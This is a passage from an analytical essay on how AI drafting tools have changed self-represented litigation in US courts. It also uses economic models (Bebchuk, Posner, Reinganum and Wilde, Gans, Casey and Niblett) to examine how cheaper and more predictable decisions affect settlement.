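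Vermont shows how large the response can be when many people have the same claim. Its federal court received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new claimants wanted a judge to order the US immigration service to decide an application it had left pending. Online groups of applicants had shared instructions for suing in Vermont, where the court was small and fast. One Reddit user described drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot, then paying a lawyer $150 on the freelance site Fiverr to polish them.

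Some of these people might otherwise have sued in another state, so the Vermont figures overstate the number of new claims. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national self-represented share by less than half a percentage point. Still, the episode suggests that a cheap way of preparing a claim spreads fastest when the claims are nearly identical and one person's documents can serve as a model for the next person's.

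### Whether AI caused the increase

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so there are no courts without AI to use for comparison. Cohen-Sasson therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before an event, extends it forward, and tests whether later figures jump or gradually climb away from that line.

Before ChatGPT appeared, the share of cases with a self-represented claimant was almost flat, rising by 0.08 percentage points a year. Afterward, it climbed about 0.73 points a quarter faster, though there was no statistically significant jump at the time of the release. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share had reached 22.3%, and the estimated cumulative increase over the old trend was about eight points. Controlling for the pandemic made almost no difference.

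A gradual climb is consistent with people slowly learning to use a tool, but also with any other cause that grew stronger between 2023 and 2025. The two studies rely largely on the same federal records, so their agreement about the increase is not independent evidence about its cause.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy were too quick to attribute the increase to AI, and it offers several other explanations. Shah and Levy write that they have not identified a causal effect, but their conclusion describes the increase as "technology-driven".

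One is household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers, but they are respondents, and the number of self-represented respondents fell. Financial strain could still lead claimants, such as people who have been cheated or fired, to sue without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson's data give only limited support to this explanation. The share of self-represented litigants whose filing fee was waived because of low income fell from 42% to 36%. Total filings grew by more than half, so the number of poor litigants probably still rose, but other people accounted for most of the growth.

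Georgetown Law also points to the financial crisis, saying that self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of the federal docket to 14%. If that is right, the recession had an effect almost as large as the recent increase. Shah and Levy, however, describe those years as stable, citing earlier research that found no effect from the recession. Cohen-Sasson's nearly flat trend line from 2008 to 2022 also shows no lasting rise, though a straight line could hide a temporary one.

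The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to dismiss as an explanation. During 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost most of its lawyers. If companies and officials behave worse when they don't fear a regulator, more people will have reason to sue, especially in the consumer and civil rights cases where self-representation grew. This could explain part of the increase of about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025, the largest in the series, but not the earlier rise to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office. Neither study can separate this effect from AI's.

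Georgetown Law is partly right that the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In a second series in Shah and Levy's appendix, which uses different records and gives higher shares, the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, but this only returned it to its 2019 level, before the pandemic. In fiscal 2023, self-represented cases were about 4,000 above their long-run average, but represented cases had also risen, so the self-represented share in the main series stayed flat. That looks more like a general rise in litigation than an effect of AI. Measured from 2023 instead of the long-run average, the later increase is about 14,000 cases rather than 18,000.

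AI probably explains a substantial part of the increase. It fits the timing, the spread across the country, the concentration among claimants and the types of case better than any single alternative. But these comparisons cannot show how many of those 14,000 cases people would have filed without AI.

### What AI detectors can establish

Text detectors offer more direct evidence that people are using AI, though they have serious limits. For each year from 2019 to 2026, Shah and Levy took 200 complaints from a public archive of court records and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. The sample includes complaints by represented parties, although Georgetown Law describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. It probably overrepresents those parties, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload much of the archive. The 18% figure for early 2026 is therefore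 not the share of self-represented claimants using AI, which could well be higher.

The reply's other objections are that the main test of Pangram's accuracy did not use legal documents, that detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language, and that they can miss AI text that someone has reworded. Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, which largely answers the worry about false alarms in legal documents. But the sample may have included few complaints by self-represented second-language writers, so some doubt remains about that group. Missed AI text would make the true figure higher than the one reported.

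Cohen-Sasson built a different measure for 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. It gives higher scores to complaints with sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so the increase in the share of complaints above a fixed score is more useful than the share itself. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that did not use a court form and 4.3 points among form complaints, which leave less room for free writing.

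The measure can miss people who used AI to research or plan a complaint and then wrote it themselves. It also cannot identify which individual complaints involved AI. The flagged group includes some people who write in that style without AI, which matters when comparing how its members fared in court.

*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examines complaints in four state courts. It reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. That range supports Georgetown Law's distrust of any single percentage. A rise in the flagged share, measured with constant settings, is more trustworthy than the share in a given year.

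To calibrate the detectors, the researchers collected filings that judges had criticised for citing nonexistent cases, a mistake that strongly suggests AI wrote them. They then estimated the share of new complaints that were closer to those filings than to filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the 2026 share was also above a third in San Francisco, and that both figures exclude debt collection.

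Signs of AI use increased most steeply in complaints from self-represented litigants. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with such signs rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These shares are much higher than the federal figures, but the detection methods and samples differ too much for a direct comparison.

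The Stanford figures measure how people write complaints, not how many they file. Dan Ho, one of the researchers, told Focal News that many self-represented litigants use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library. Some of them would have sued anyway, so a court could find AI in most of its self-represented complaints and still have no more cases than before.

### More filings in each case

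AI drafting also seems to have changed what happens after a case begins. A court's docket is its running record of a case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or scheduled hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases, covering 54 of the 94 federal district courts and about 80% of self-represented filings.

Before AI, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3, a rise of 38%. The number of cases also grew, so the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. More of that increase came from additional cases than from additional entries per case. Most of the growth came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

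In simple self-represented cases, docket entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In complex ones they hardly changed, from 19.0 to 19.2. The average for represented cases also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers were using AI too. Docket entries are a crude measure of work, since a one-page notice counts as much as a long motion, but each one requires some attention from the court.

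This matters for decision costs because cheaper documents save a party less if it then writes more of them. If AI halved the cost of each filing and a litigant made 38% more filings, total spending would fall by 31% instead of 50%. A respondent would spend more if its lawyers charged the same as before but had more filings to answer.

Cases did not take noticeably longer, at least over the period the data can cover. Shah and Levy included only cases old enough to have had a full 180 days to finish, because a case filed last month can appear among finished cases only if it ended very quickly. The share that ended within 180 days was about the same after ChatGPT as from 2015 to 2019. Other periods, from 90 days to a year, gave similar results. Judges and their staff had so far absorbed the extra filings without a visible delay, though a backlog could take longer to appear.

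### Why the two studies differ on outcomes

Shah and Levy found that outcomes stayed broadly stable. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and judgments against the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

Georgetown Law treats the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as possible signs of improvement, but leaves out the rise in dismissals, which usually leave a claimant with nothing. Dismissals and losses combined fell from about 79% to 76%. The change is small and the figures cover only fast-moving cases, so there is little reason to think that self-represented litigants were doing much better or much worse.

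Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints did worse than others. Among non-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release in cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints and 53.6% of unflagged ones. Flagged cases also ended more often before the respondent had filed an answer (48% versus 39%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in unflagged ones.

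These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI, whereas Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints after AI, in only two categories of case. Flagged complaints made up 406 of the 2,317 finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. The two groups together had a dismissal rate of about 54.9%, only 1.3 percentage points above the rate for unflagged complaints. A difference of that size would be very hard to see in Shah and Levy's overall figures, and the small rise in dismissals they found is consistent with it.

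The gap also doesn't necessarily mean that AI made anyone's complaint worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without the specific facts a judge needs, or encourage people with doubtful claims by agreeing with them. It may also help people file claims they would once have abandoned. But about 79% of the flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones, and newcomers might do worse whatever software they used.

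The dates of the cases could also create some of the gap. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they were newer on average when the data ended. Many recent cases were still open, and those that had finished were disproportionately ones that ended early. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem of unfinished cases. Tracking each complaint for the same length of time, as Shah and Levy did, would show how much of the gap remains.

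There were too few judgments to compare win rates usefully. Claimants won three of the 47 flagged non-form cases with a clear judgment (6.4%), and 8.4% of the unflagged ones. Settlements were far more common. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025. Even with no improvement in their odds, more people were leaving court with an agreement, though the records don't show how much money they received.

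## Does a cheaper decision make parties less willing to settle?

In theory, a cheaper decision makes parties less willing to settle, because settling saves them less. The size of the effect depends on why bargaining fails. Economists usually attribute failure to either disagreement about who would win or information that only one party has.

### When both sides agree about the odds

In the earlier example, a builder and a client agreed that the builder had a 60% chance of winning $10,000. With costs of $2,000 each, their settlement range ran from $4,000 to $8,000.

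Where they settle within that range depends on how they bargain. A survey of the theory, Daughety and Reinganum's *Settlement* (2012), shows that a party who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer captures the whole saving. The builder would demand $8,000, and the client could do no better by refusing. If the client made the offer instead, it would be $4,000. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, makes the common assumption that the parties split the saving equally. If p is the claimant's chance of winning and J is the award, they then settle at:

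pJ + (respondent's cost − claimant's cost) / 2

The table applies this formula to the builder and the client.

| Builder's cost | Client's cost | Settlement range | Settlement if they split the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000–$8,000 | $6,000 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $5,500–$8,000 | $6,750 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $4,000–$6,500 | $5,250 |
| $500 | $500 | $5,500–$6,500 | $6,000 |

The parties settle in every row. If only one side's costs fall, the settlement amount shifts in that side's favour by half of what that side would save. The second row roughly describes claimants who draft their own papers with AI while the respondent still pays a lawyer.

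An automated arbitrator that cut both sides' costs equally would leave the settlement price at $6,000 but narrow the bargaining range, so a stubborn or skilled negotiator would have less to gain. *Will AI Make Law Productive?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, makes the related argument that settlements are a poorer substitute for a court's judgment when trials are expensive and the parties' costs are unequal.

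If the parties agree about the odds and negotiating is free, they will settle whenever a decision costs anything. But negotiating also takes time and money, so Richard Posner (1973), in *Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, compared the cost of a decision with the cost of reaching a settlement. If each side would pay a lawyer $300 to negotiate, settling saves money when C is $4,000. When C is $400, settling costs more than a decision, so even parties who agreed completely about the case would let the software decide it. AI could also make negotiating cheaper, and settlement would then become less attractive only if the cost of a decision fell by more than the cost of negotiating.

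### When both sides expect to do well

The theory that optimism causes trials dates from the early 1970s. Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, developed it for criminal cases, where a plea bargain takes the place of a settlement. In his model, the prosecutor wants as many convictions as the budget allows and gives more weight to those that carry long sentences. If the prosecutor and the defendant agree on the chance of conviction, they make a deal unless the defendant likes taking risks. In 1967, 73% of the 31,535 people charged in US federal courts pleaded guilty and 13% went to trial.

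Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to civil claims. Suppose the builder puts its chance of winning at 70%, but the client puts it at 40%. With costs of $2,000 each, the builder will accept $5,000 or more and the client will pay up to $6,000, so they can still settle. If costs fall by 35%, to $1,300 each, the builder wants at least $5,700 and the client will pay at most $5,300, so the same dispute now goes to a decision.

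In general, the parties go to a decision when:

(claimant's estimate of p − respondent's estimate of p) × J > C

On a $10,000 claim with decision costs of $4,000, both sides can gain by settling if their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by less than 40 percentage points. The limit falls to 26 points when costs are $2,600 and to 4 points when they are $400, and opponents in a lawsuit rarely agree that closely.

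The effect depends on the ratio of C to J, so a cheap decision on a small claim has much the same effect as an expensive decision on a large one. Costs of $4,000 on a $100,000 claim also offset a gap of only 4 points. Richard Posner cited a 1970 book on insurance claims by H. Laurence Ross and a 1973 federal report on medical malpractice as evidence that higher stakes make litigation more likely. Their findings support the theory, although large claims differ from small ones in other ways and usually cost more to fight.

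The British rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, strengthens the effect of optimism because each party expects the other to pay. With the original costs of $2,000 each, the builder now expects $7,000 from the award, less a 30% chance of paying the $4,000 total costs, or $5,800. The client sees a 40% chance of paying $14,000 for the award and costs, or an expected loss of $5,600. The builder won't accept less than $5,800 and the client won't pay more than $5,600, so they go to a decision, although they would settle if each paid their own costs. This gives designers of an automated forum who want to encourage settlement some reason to make each side pay its own costs.

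Pessimists, by contrast, would settle even if a decision were free. If a $1,000 claim is at stake and each side gives itself only a 10% chance of winning, the claimant will take anything above $100 and the respondent will pay anything up to $900. John Gould, another economist who developed the theory, noticed that the two pessimists could instead agree to litigate and each bet heavily on their own defeat. Richard Posner thought this unimportant in practice, because courts wouldn't enforce such a bet and both sides would try to lose if they made one.

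The main objection to the optimism theory is that sensible people should learn from disagreement. A builder who discovers that the client is equally confident ought to wonder what the client knows. Daughety and Reinganum argue that rational parties can disagree about the odds only if they have different information. But real litigants are not always rational. Laboratory experiments by Babcock and colleagues found that people predict case outcomes with a bias in their own favour. In a model by Oren Bar-Gill, confident parties hold out for more and get better settlements, which would help the bias persist.

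### When one side knows more

Even rational parties can fail to settle if one of them has private information. The client, for example, might have emails about the work that the builder has never seen, and so know much better than the builder how a decision would go. Bebchuk (1984) built the standard model of this problem in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*.

In a simple version, the respondent knows p, the claimant's chance of winning. The claimant knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w. The claimant makes one demand, and if the respondent refuses it, the case goes to a decision.

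The respondent accepts any demand up to pJ plus the respondent's own cost, so respondents with weak defences accept and those with strong defences refuse. For any demand, a respondent whose p equals a cut-off, q, is indifferent between paying and fighting. That demand equals qJ plus the respondent's cost.

A claimant who raises the demand collects more from every respondent who still accepts, but loses the settlements with respondents who were only just willing to accept the lower demand. Each of those respondents would have paid qJ plus their own cost of a decision, whereas a decision is worth only qJ minus the claimant's own cost to the claimant. The claimant therefore loses C, the parties' combined cost of a decision, whenever a slightly higher demand causes a refusal.

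Let b be the top of the range of p. The share of respondents who accept is (b − q)/w. Raising the cut-off by a small amount d increases the demand by Jd, and makes a further share d/w refuse. The claimant stops raising the demand when the gain equals the loss:

Jd × (b − q)/w = C × d/w

This simplifies to b − q = C/J. Dividing by w gives the share who settle, C/(Jw), and the rest go to a decision:

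Share decided = 1 − C/(Jw)

The share cannot fall below zero. If C is larger than Jw, the claimant makes a demand low enough for every respondent to accept.

In a $10,000 claim where p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, Jw is $4,000. If C is $3,000, split equally between the parties, the claimant demands $5,500, and the 25% of respondents with p below 0.4 refuse. Across 1,000 such disputes, demanding another $100 would bring in about $75,000 from the 750 respondents who accept. But 25 of them would then refuse, and claimants would lose $3,000 on each, or $75,000 in total. The claimant therefore has no reason to ask for more.

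If C is only $400, each refusal costs the claimant $400 instead of $3,000, so the claimant does better with a much more aggressive demand of $6,800, which 90% of respondents refuse. The table shows several other values of C, again split equally.

| C | Claimant's demand | Share decided | Total decision costs for 1,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $5,000 | 0% | $0 |
| $3,000 | $5,500 | 25% | $750,000 |
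| $1,950 | $6,025 | 51% | about $1,000,000 |
| $1,000 | $6,500 | 75% | $750,000 |
| $400 | $6,800 | 90% | $360,000 |

The fall from $3,000 to $1,950 is the same 35% cut as in the earlier table of filings. In this example, it would double the number of decisions and increase total spending on them by a third. Richard Posner warned in 1973 that making litigation cheaper could have this perverse result. The formula suggests that the danger is greatest for moderate cuts. Total spending peaks when C is half of Jw, here $2,000, and a very large cut reduces spending even though almost everyone goes to a decision.

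These totals assume a fixed number of disputes, but a cheaper forum would also attract new claims, many of them small. For a $1,000 claim with the same range of odds, Jw is $400. If C is also $400, all of these disputes settle, while 90% of the $10,000 disputes go to a decision. The overall settlement rate might therefore fall by much less than the rate for claims of any given size. A forum's managers could see a stable settlement rate and wrongly conclude that cheap decisions had not affected bargaining.

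### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that both parties are indifferent to risk, that the claimant makes a single demand and that the decision-maker discovers the truth. It also assumes that the claimant would proceed after a refusal. This last assumption is reasonable in the $3,000 example, because the respondents who refuse have an average p of 0.35 and the claimant therefore still expects $3,500 from a decision, at a cost of $1,500. With a weaker claim, the respondent might refuse, hoping the claimant would give up.

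The assumption of a single demand is less restrictive than it looks. Daughety and Reinganum discuss models in which the parties take turns making offers or both make proposals at once, and the results are often the same. In a model by Kathryn Spier with several rounds, all the bargaining happens in the last round if negotiating is free.

The even spread of p matters more. Daughety and Reinganum also work through a case where the private information takes only two values. Suppose the claimant has lost either $25,000 or $75,000, with equal probability, and only the claimant knows which. The respondent is certainly liable and makes the offer, and a decision costs each side $10,000. The respondent's best offer is $15,000, which is what a claimant with the smaller loss would keep after paying for a decision. Claimants with the larger loss refuse, so half the disputes go to a decision.

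If each side's cost falls from 10 to 1, the respondent raises the offer to 24, claimants with the smaller loss still accept, and half the disputes are still decided. In this example, a 90% cut in costs doesn't change the settlement rate. Costs change the rate only when they cross a threshold. If C were above 50, the respondent would offer enough for every claimant to accept. The jump from 25% to 90% in the earlier example therefore depends on many respondents being so close to the cut-off that a slightly higher demand would make them refuse.

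### When the better-informed party makes the offer

Bebchuk's model is called a screening model because the uninformed party makes an offer that separates strong cases from weak ones. In a signalling model, the informed party makes the offer, and the offer reveals information. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, analysed a claimant who knows the true loss and makes a demand to a respondent who doesn't.

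If the respondent accepted every demand, claimants with small losses would pretend to have large ones. The respondent therefore refuses high demands more often than low ones. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) explains that claimants with large losses are willing to risk refusal because they know the court would award them more. Claimants with small losses find it safer to ask for less. Each demand therefore reveals the claimant's true loss, but only because the respondent sometimes refuses honest demands.

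With the same losses of 25 or 75 and costs of 10 each, a claimant with the smaller loss demands 35, and the respondent always accepts. A claimant with the larger loss demands 85, and the respondent refuses about 71% of the time, so 36% of all disputes go to a decision. If costs fall to 1 each, a claimant who exaggerates loses less when the dispute is decided. The respondent then has to refuse high demands 96% of the time to deter exaggeration, and the share of disputes decided rises to 48%.

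The result is closer to Bebchuk's if there are many possible losses. The respondent then refuses a claimant whose loss is x above the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − e^(−x/C), where e is about 2.718. If losses are spread evenly over a range of $4,000, about 45% of disputes are decided when C is $3,000 and 90% when it is $400. The screening model with the same range and costs gives 25% and 90%. Cheap decisions reduce settlement in both models, but by less here because signalling already leads to more decisions when costs are high.

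The two theories of bargaining failure make different predictions about cost rules. In Reinganum and Wilde's model of hidden information, the chance of a trial doesn't depend on who bears the costs if the parties are indifferent to risk. In the optimism model, making the loser pay leads to more trials. A designer who thinks litigants are mostly overconfident should therefore care more about the cost rule than one who thinks they are mostly hiding information.

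### Costs already spent, and delay

C includes only costs that the parties can still avoid by settling, so it excludes money already spent, such as the fee for an expert's report. Daughety and Reinganum note that bargaining gets harder to explain once a trial is under way, because the avoidable costs keep shrinking.

This could matter a lot for software that decides cases on documents. In the American Arbitration Association's process, the parties do most of their work at the start. Suppose each side spends $800 on its submission and would spend another $200 before the award. C is $2,000 before they start writing and $400 after they finish. In a conventional case that ends in a hearing, more of the costs come late, so the parties still have a reason to settle after they have seen each other's evidence. A documents-only forum could preserve some of that incentive by charging most of its fee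 just before the decision, or by refunding it to parties who settle.

The speed of a decision also affects settlement, separately from its cost. If both parties are equally impatient, delay lowers the settlement price but doesn't change the width of the range. If the claimant is more impatient, delay also widens the range. Suppose the decision in the original builder example would take a year, and a dollar paid then is worth 80 cents now to the builder and 95 cents now to the client. With costs of $2,000 each, paid now, the builder will take as little as $2,800 and the client will pay up to $7,700. The range is $4,900 wide, compared with $4,000 for an immediate decision. A fast forum would therefore raise the price that claimants who are short of money can get, but also make settlement slightly less likely.

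### Why some people would still settle if decisions were almost free

One reason is that a decision is a gamble, and most people would pay something to avoid a large one. Suppose the client has $20,000 in savings and faces a 60% chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $6,000, but under a standard formula for risk aversion, the client would pay up to about $6,800 to avoid the decision. A builder who is indifferent to risk would accept anything above $6,000, so the two have about $800 to share by settling, even when C is zero.

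That $800 is enough to offset a disagreement of only 8 percentage points about the odds. For small claims the incentive almost disappears. If the same client faced a 60% chance of losing $500, avoiding the risk would be worth only about $1.50. A company that handles thousands of small disputes has even less reason to worry about each one. Fear of risk should therefore preserve some settlements in large disputes, but not in the small ones where very cheap decisions would be most useful.

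Settlement terms can also be more flexible than a judge's order. Suppose the client is withholding payment because of a leak that the builder could fix for $800, while another firm would charge $2,000. An agreement that includes the repair saves the parties $1,200 between them, however cheap a decision is. Parties who expect to work together again have a similar reason to agree, since a builder who takes a client to arbitration probably won't get the next job. But non-monetary stakes can also prevent a deal. Daughety and Reinganum mention Shavell's point that parents who agree about the odds may still be unable to settle a custody dispute when the law allows only one of them to have custody.

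Some respondents settle to keep a dispute quiet. In one of Daughety and Reinganum's models, when a product has injured many people, a confidential settlement with the first claimant can keep the others from learning they have a case. This motive should be stronger in a public court than in private arbitration, where the award may be confidential anyway.

Getting a decision also takes effort, which keeps C above zero even if the forum charges nothing. The parties choose how much effort to make. Richard Posner pointed out that one side's spending may lead the other to spend more, and in some later models each side's effort raises its chance of winning, so C may stay high even as drafting gets cheaper. On the other hand, some people want their case to be heard and decided, and a cheap decision would make that possible.

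### Evidence from real disputes

The evidence is much less precise than the theory. Henry Farber and Michelle White used data from a hospital to study whether unequal information affected settlement. According to Daughety and Reinganum's survey, it affected how often and how quickly cases settled. That supports Bebchuk's explanation of why bargaining fails, but the study did not test what happens when decisions get cheaper.

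The long decline in American trials is also consistent with the theory, if legal work has become more expensive. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that AI could reverse the decline by making legal work cheaper. But the post uses falling trial rates, along with crude price indices, as evidence that costs have risen, so the decline can't also be independent evidence that higher costs cause settlement.

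British employment tribunal fees made a decision more expensive. A fee payable before the hearing increases C, so it should encourage both sides to settle before the worker pays it. Yet the Ministry of Justice heard of employers who waited to see whether the worker would pay. They seem to have been betting that the worker would drop the claim, a possibility that Bebchuk's model excludes by assumption. A higher cost can therefore discourage settlement when it makes the claimant's threat to proceed less believable, and removing that cost could encourage settlement.

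Li's estimate of extra judgments from China's internet courts is little help in answering this question because it doesn't separate disputes that would otherwise have settled from new claims.

In the most recent comparison, from the American federal courts, the share of quickly ended self-represented cases that settled rose slightly after AI drafting tools arrived. The bargaining models would predict fewer settlements if claimants' costs fell and nothing else changed. But respondents in these cases also had more filings to answer, so C may not have fallen. New claimants may also have brought disputes that were easier to settle. These figures are a reason not to predict that cheaper paperwork will make settlement collapse, but software that lowered both sides' costs could have a different effect.

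## Does a more predictable decision make parties more willing to settle?

A more predictable decision usually makes parties more willing to settle if both sides can see the prediction and believe it. But software that makes decisions more predictable may also make them cheaper, which makes parties less willing to settle.

In Bebchuk's model, the share of disputes that reach a decision is 1 − C/(Jw), where J is the award and w is the width of the range in which the claimant's chance of winning might lie. The table shows how this share changes for a $10,000 claim when costs fall and the range also narrows.

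| Decision costs (C) | Range for the claimant's chance of winning | Jw | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.30–0.70 | $4,000 | 25% |
| $1,950 | 0.30–0.70 | $4,000 | 51% |
| $1,950 | 0.37–0.63 | $2,600 | 25% |
| $400 | 0.30–0.70 | $4,000 | 90% |
| $400 | 0.48–0.52 | $400 | 0% |
| $100 | 0.48–0.52 | $400 | 75% |

If costs fall by 35%, narrowing the range by 35% brings the share of cases decided back to 25%. When costs are $400, narrowing the range to 0.48–0.52 makes every case settle, but if costs then fall to $100, three-quarters of cases go to a decision. The settlement rate depends on the ratio of C to Jw, so knowing that a new forum is more predictable isn't enough to forecast it.

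Failing to settle also matters less to the parties in the last row, where decisions cost them an average of $75 per dispute, compared with $750 in the first row.

Cheap decisions might even make disputes less predictable. Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that generative AI makes it cheaper to litigate and to write contracts that cover more of what could go wrong. Cheaper drafting should prevent some disputes, but cheaper litigation reduces the incentive to settle and leads parties to leave more gaps in their contracts, presumably because gaps cost less to resolve in court. Thompson therefore considers the overall effect on litigation uncertain in areas such as contract law.

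### Consistent decisions and hidden evidence

A more consistent adjudicator can widen the range of expected awards. Suppose the builder is claiming $10,000 and doesn't know whether the client has damaging emails. Human judges vary, so a client with the emails loses 70% of the time and a client without them loses 30% of the time. If software always reached the right answer, a client with the emails would always lose and a client without them would always win. The expected awards against the two kinds of client would then differ by $10,000 instead of $4,000, and the builder still couldn't tell which kind of client he faced.

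Consistent decisions can make hidden evidence more important. They help the parties settle if both sides have already exchanged their evidence and are uncertain mainly about which judge they will get. Even then, removing that uncertainty also removes some of the risk that makes cautious people want to settle.

### Turning an 80% chance into a certain win

In *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (2020), Casey and Niblett examined algorithms that decide new cases by replicating how courts decided old ones. Their *Problems with Probability* (2025) restates the settlement argument with the example of a cyclist who claims $1 million from a delivery company. Everyone agrees on the facts, and the company is liable only if its driver was an employee rather than an independent contractor. An algorithm compares the case with past ones and predicts that courts would find the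 driver to be an employee 80 times out of 100.

If a human judge will decide and both sides know the odds, the cyclist's claim should settle for around $800,000. But suppose the court turns every prediction above 50% into a win for the claimant. The cyclist is certain to win, so the settlement should be close to $1 million. A claimant with a 20% chance, who could once have settled for about $200,000, gets nothing. The change is greatest near the cut-off. Claimants with 49% and 51% chances would both have settled for about $500,000 before, but now the first gets nothing and the second gets the full amount.

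A 50% cut-off makes more sense for questions of fact, such as whose car was in a blurry photograph, because there is a true answer and choosing the more likely one minimises mistakes. In the cyclist's case, the 80% may mean that some judges would see the driver as an employee and others wouldn't. Always choosing the majority view then changes the law for the 20% of such cases that would have gone the other way.

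Casey and Niblett focus more on how much people settle for than on how often they settle, but their cut-off could also prevent settlements in close cases. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer expects the algorithm to give a probability of 52%, while the company's lawyer expects 48%. Before a human judge, their expectations would differ by only $40,000, and they would settle if decision costs were higher than that. With the cut-off, the cyclist expects $1 million and the company expects to pay nothing, so they wouldn't settle at any realistic decision cost.

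Running the algorithm would settle that argument, but Casey and Niblett expect parties to start arguing about which algorithm the court should use. Two models can produce predictions of 49% and 51% from the same facts.

They consider three alternatives to the cut-off:

- The court could award the cyclist $800,000, which is 80% of the claim. Settlements would stay near that amount, but a company with only a 2% chance of being liable would always have to pay something.
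- The court could find for the claimant in a random 80 out of 100 such cases. Settlements would again stay near $800,000, but people with identical claims would get opposite results by chance.
- The court could use the algorithm only when the claimant's chance is below 5% or above 95%. This would disturb settlements least, but human judges would still have to decide everything in between.

All of this assumes that the algorithm's predictions reflect the law accurately and that both parties know them.

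### Who would buy a prediction?

Gans asks whether parties would pay to learn the decision in advance. In his model, an independent company sells a perfect prediction of the decision, and the buyer can either show it to the other side or keep it private.

Suppose the builder and the client agree that the builder has a 60% chance of winning $10,000. A decision would cost the builder $1,000 and the client $3,000. Without a prediction, they settle for $7,000, which is the expected award of $6,000 plus $1,000 because the client saves more by settling. If the client buys a prediction and learns that the builder will lose, the client shows it to the builder, who drops the claim. If the client buys one and stays silent, the builder infers that it predicted a win for the builder, and they settle for $11,000, which is the full award plus the same $1,000.

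With the prediction, the client expects to pay 60% of $11,000, or $6,600, which is $400 less than before. The client saves this money because the builder can no longer use the client's high costs to get a payment in cases the builder is bound to lose.

But the client settles without buying the prediction. After paying $300 for it, the client would expect to have spent $6,900 in total by the end of the dispute, and the builder would expect to receive $6,600. Both do better by settling first for an amount in between, which is $6,750 if they split the difference. The company sells nothing, but the client's option to buy has cost the builder $250. Gans suggests that such companies would do better to sell subscriptions, as legal technology firms generally do.

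Parties who disagree about the odds buy predictions. Suppose a builder has a $10,000 claim against a client. The builder puts the chance of winning it at 70%, and the client puts the builder's chance at 40%. A decision would cost the builder $1,000 and the client $1,600. Without a prediction, they don't settle, because the gap between their estimates is worth $3,000 and settling would save them only $2,600. Each expects a prediction to favor their own side, so the client would pay up to $1,480 for one and the builder up to $1,210. If it is priced at $1,400, the client buys it and the dispute ends without a decision.

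Those prices depend on how much a decision costs. If both sides' costs were a tenth as large, neither would pay more than $148 for a prediction. A cheap adjudicator would therefore make it hard to sell predictions one case at a time.

Cost rules affect who values the prediction more. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the same prediction is worth $1,690 to the builder and $520 to the client. The builder can now use it to avoid paying the client's costs in a losing case. The client has less to gain because a client who wins at trial pays no costs.

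Gans concludes that a loser-pays rule raises the highest price anyone would pay if the parties would have settled anyway, and lowers it if they wouldn't have. His formulas support the first claim but not always the second. In this example the parties would not have settled under either rule, yet the highest price rises from $1,480 to $1,690.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the prediction is perfect, that the other side can verify it, and that neither party has private evidence. Each side can also work out from the price whether the other has bought a prediction, which is why silence is so revealing. Silence reveals much less with the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, because an opponent may not know that anyone has used it.

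### Predictions for dismissed workers in Mexico City

The best evidence on predictions and settlement comes from an experiment with real cases in a Mexico City labour court, where dismissed workers were suing for severance pay (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, 2018). The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% of cases settled, compared with 80% to 90% in similar courts in richer countries.

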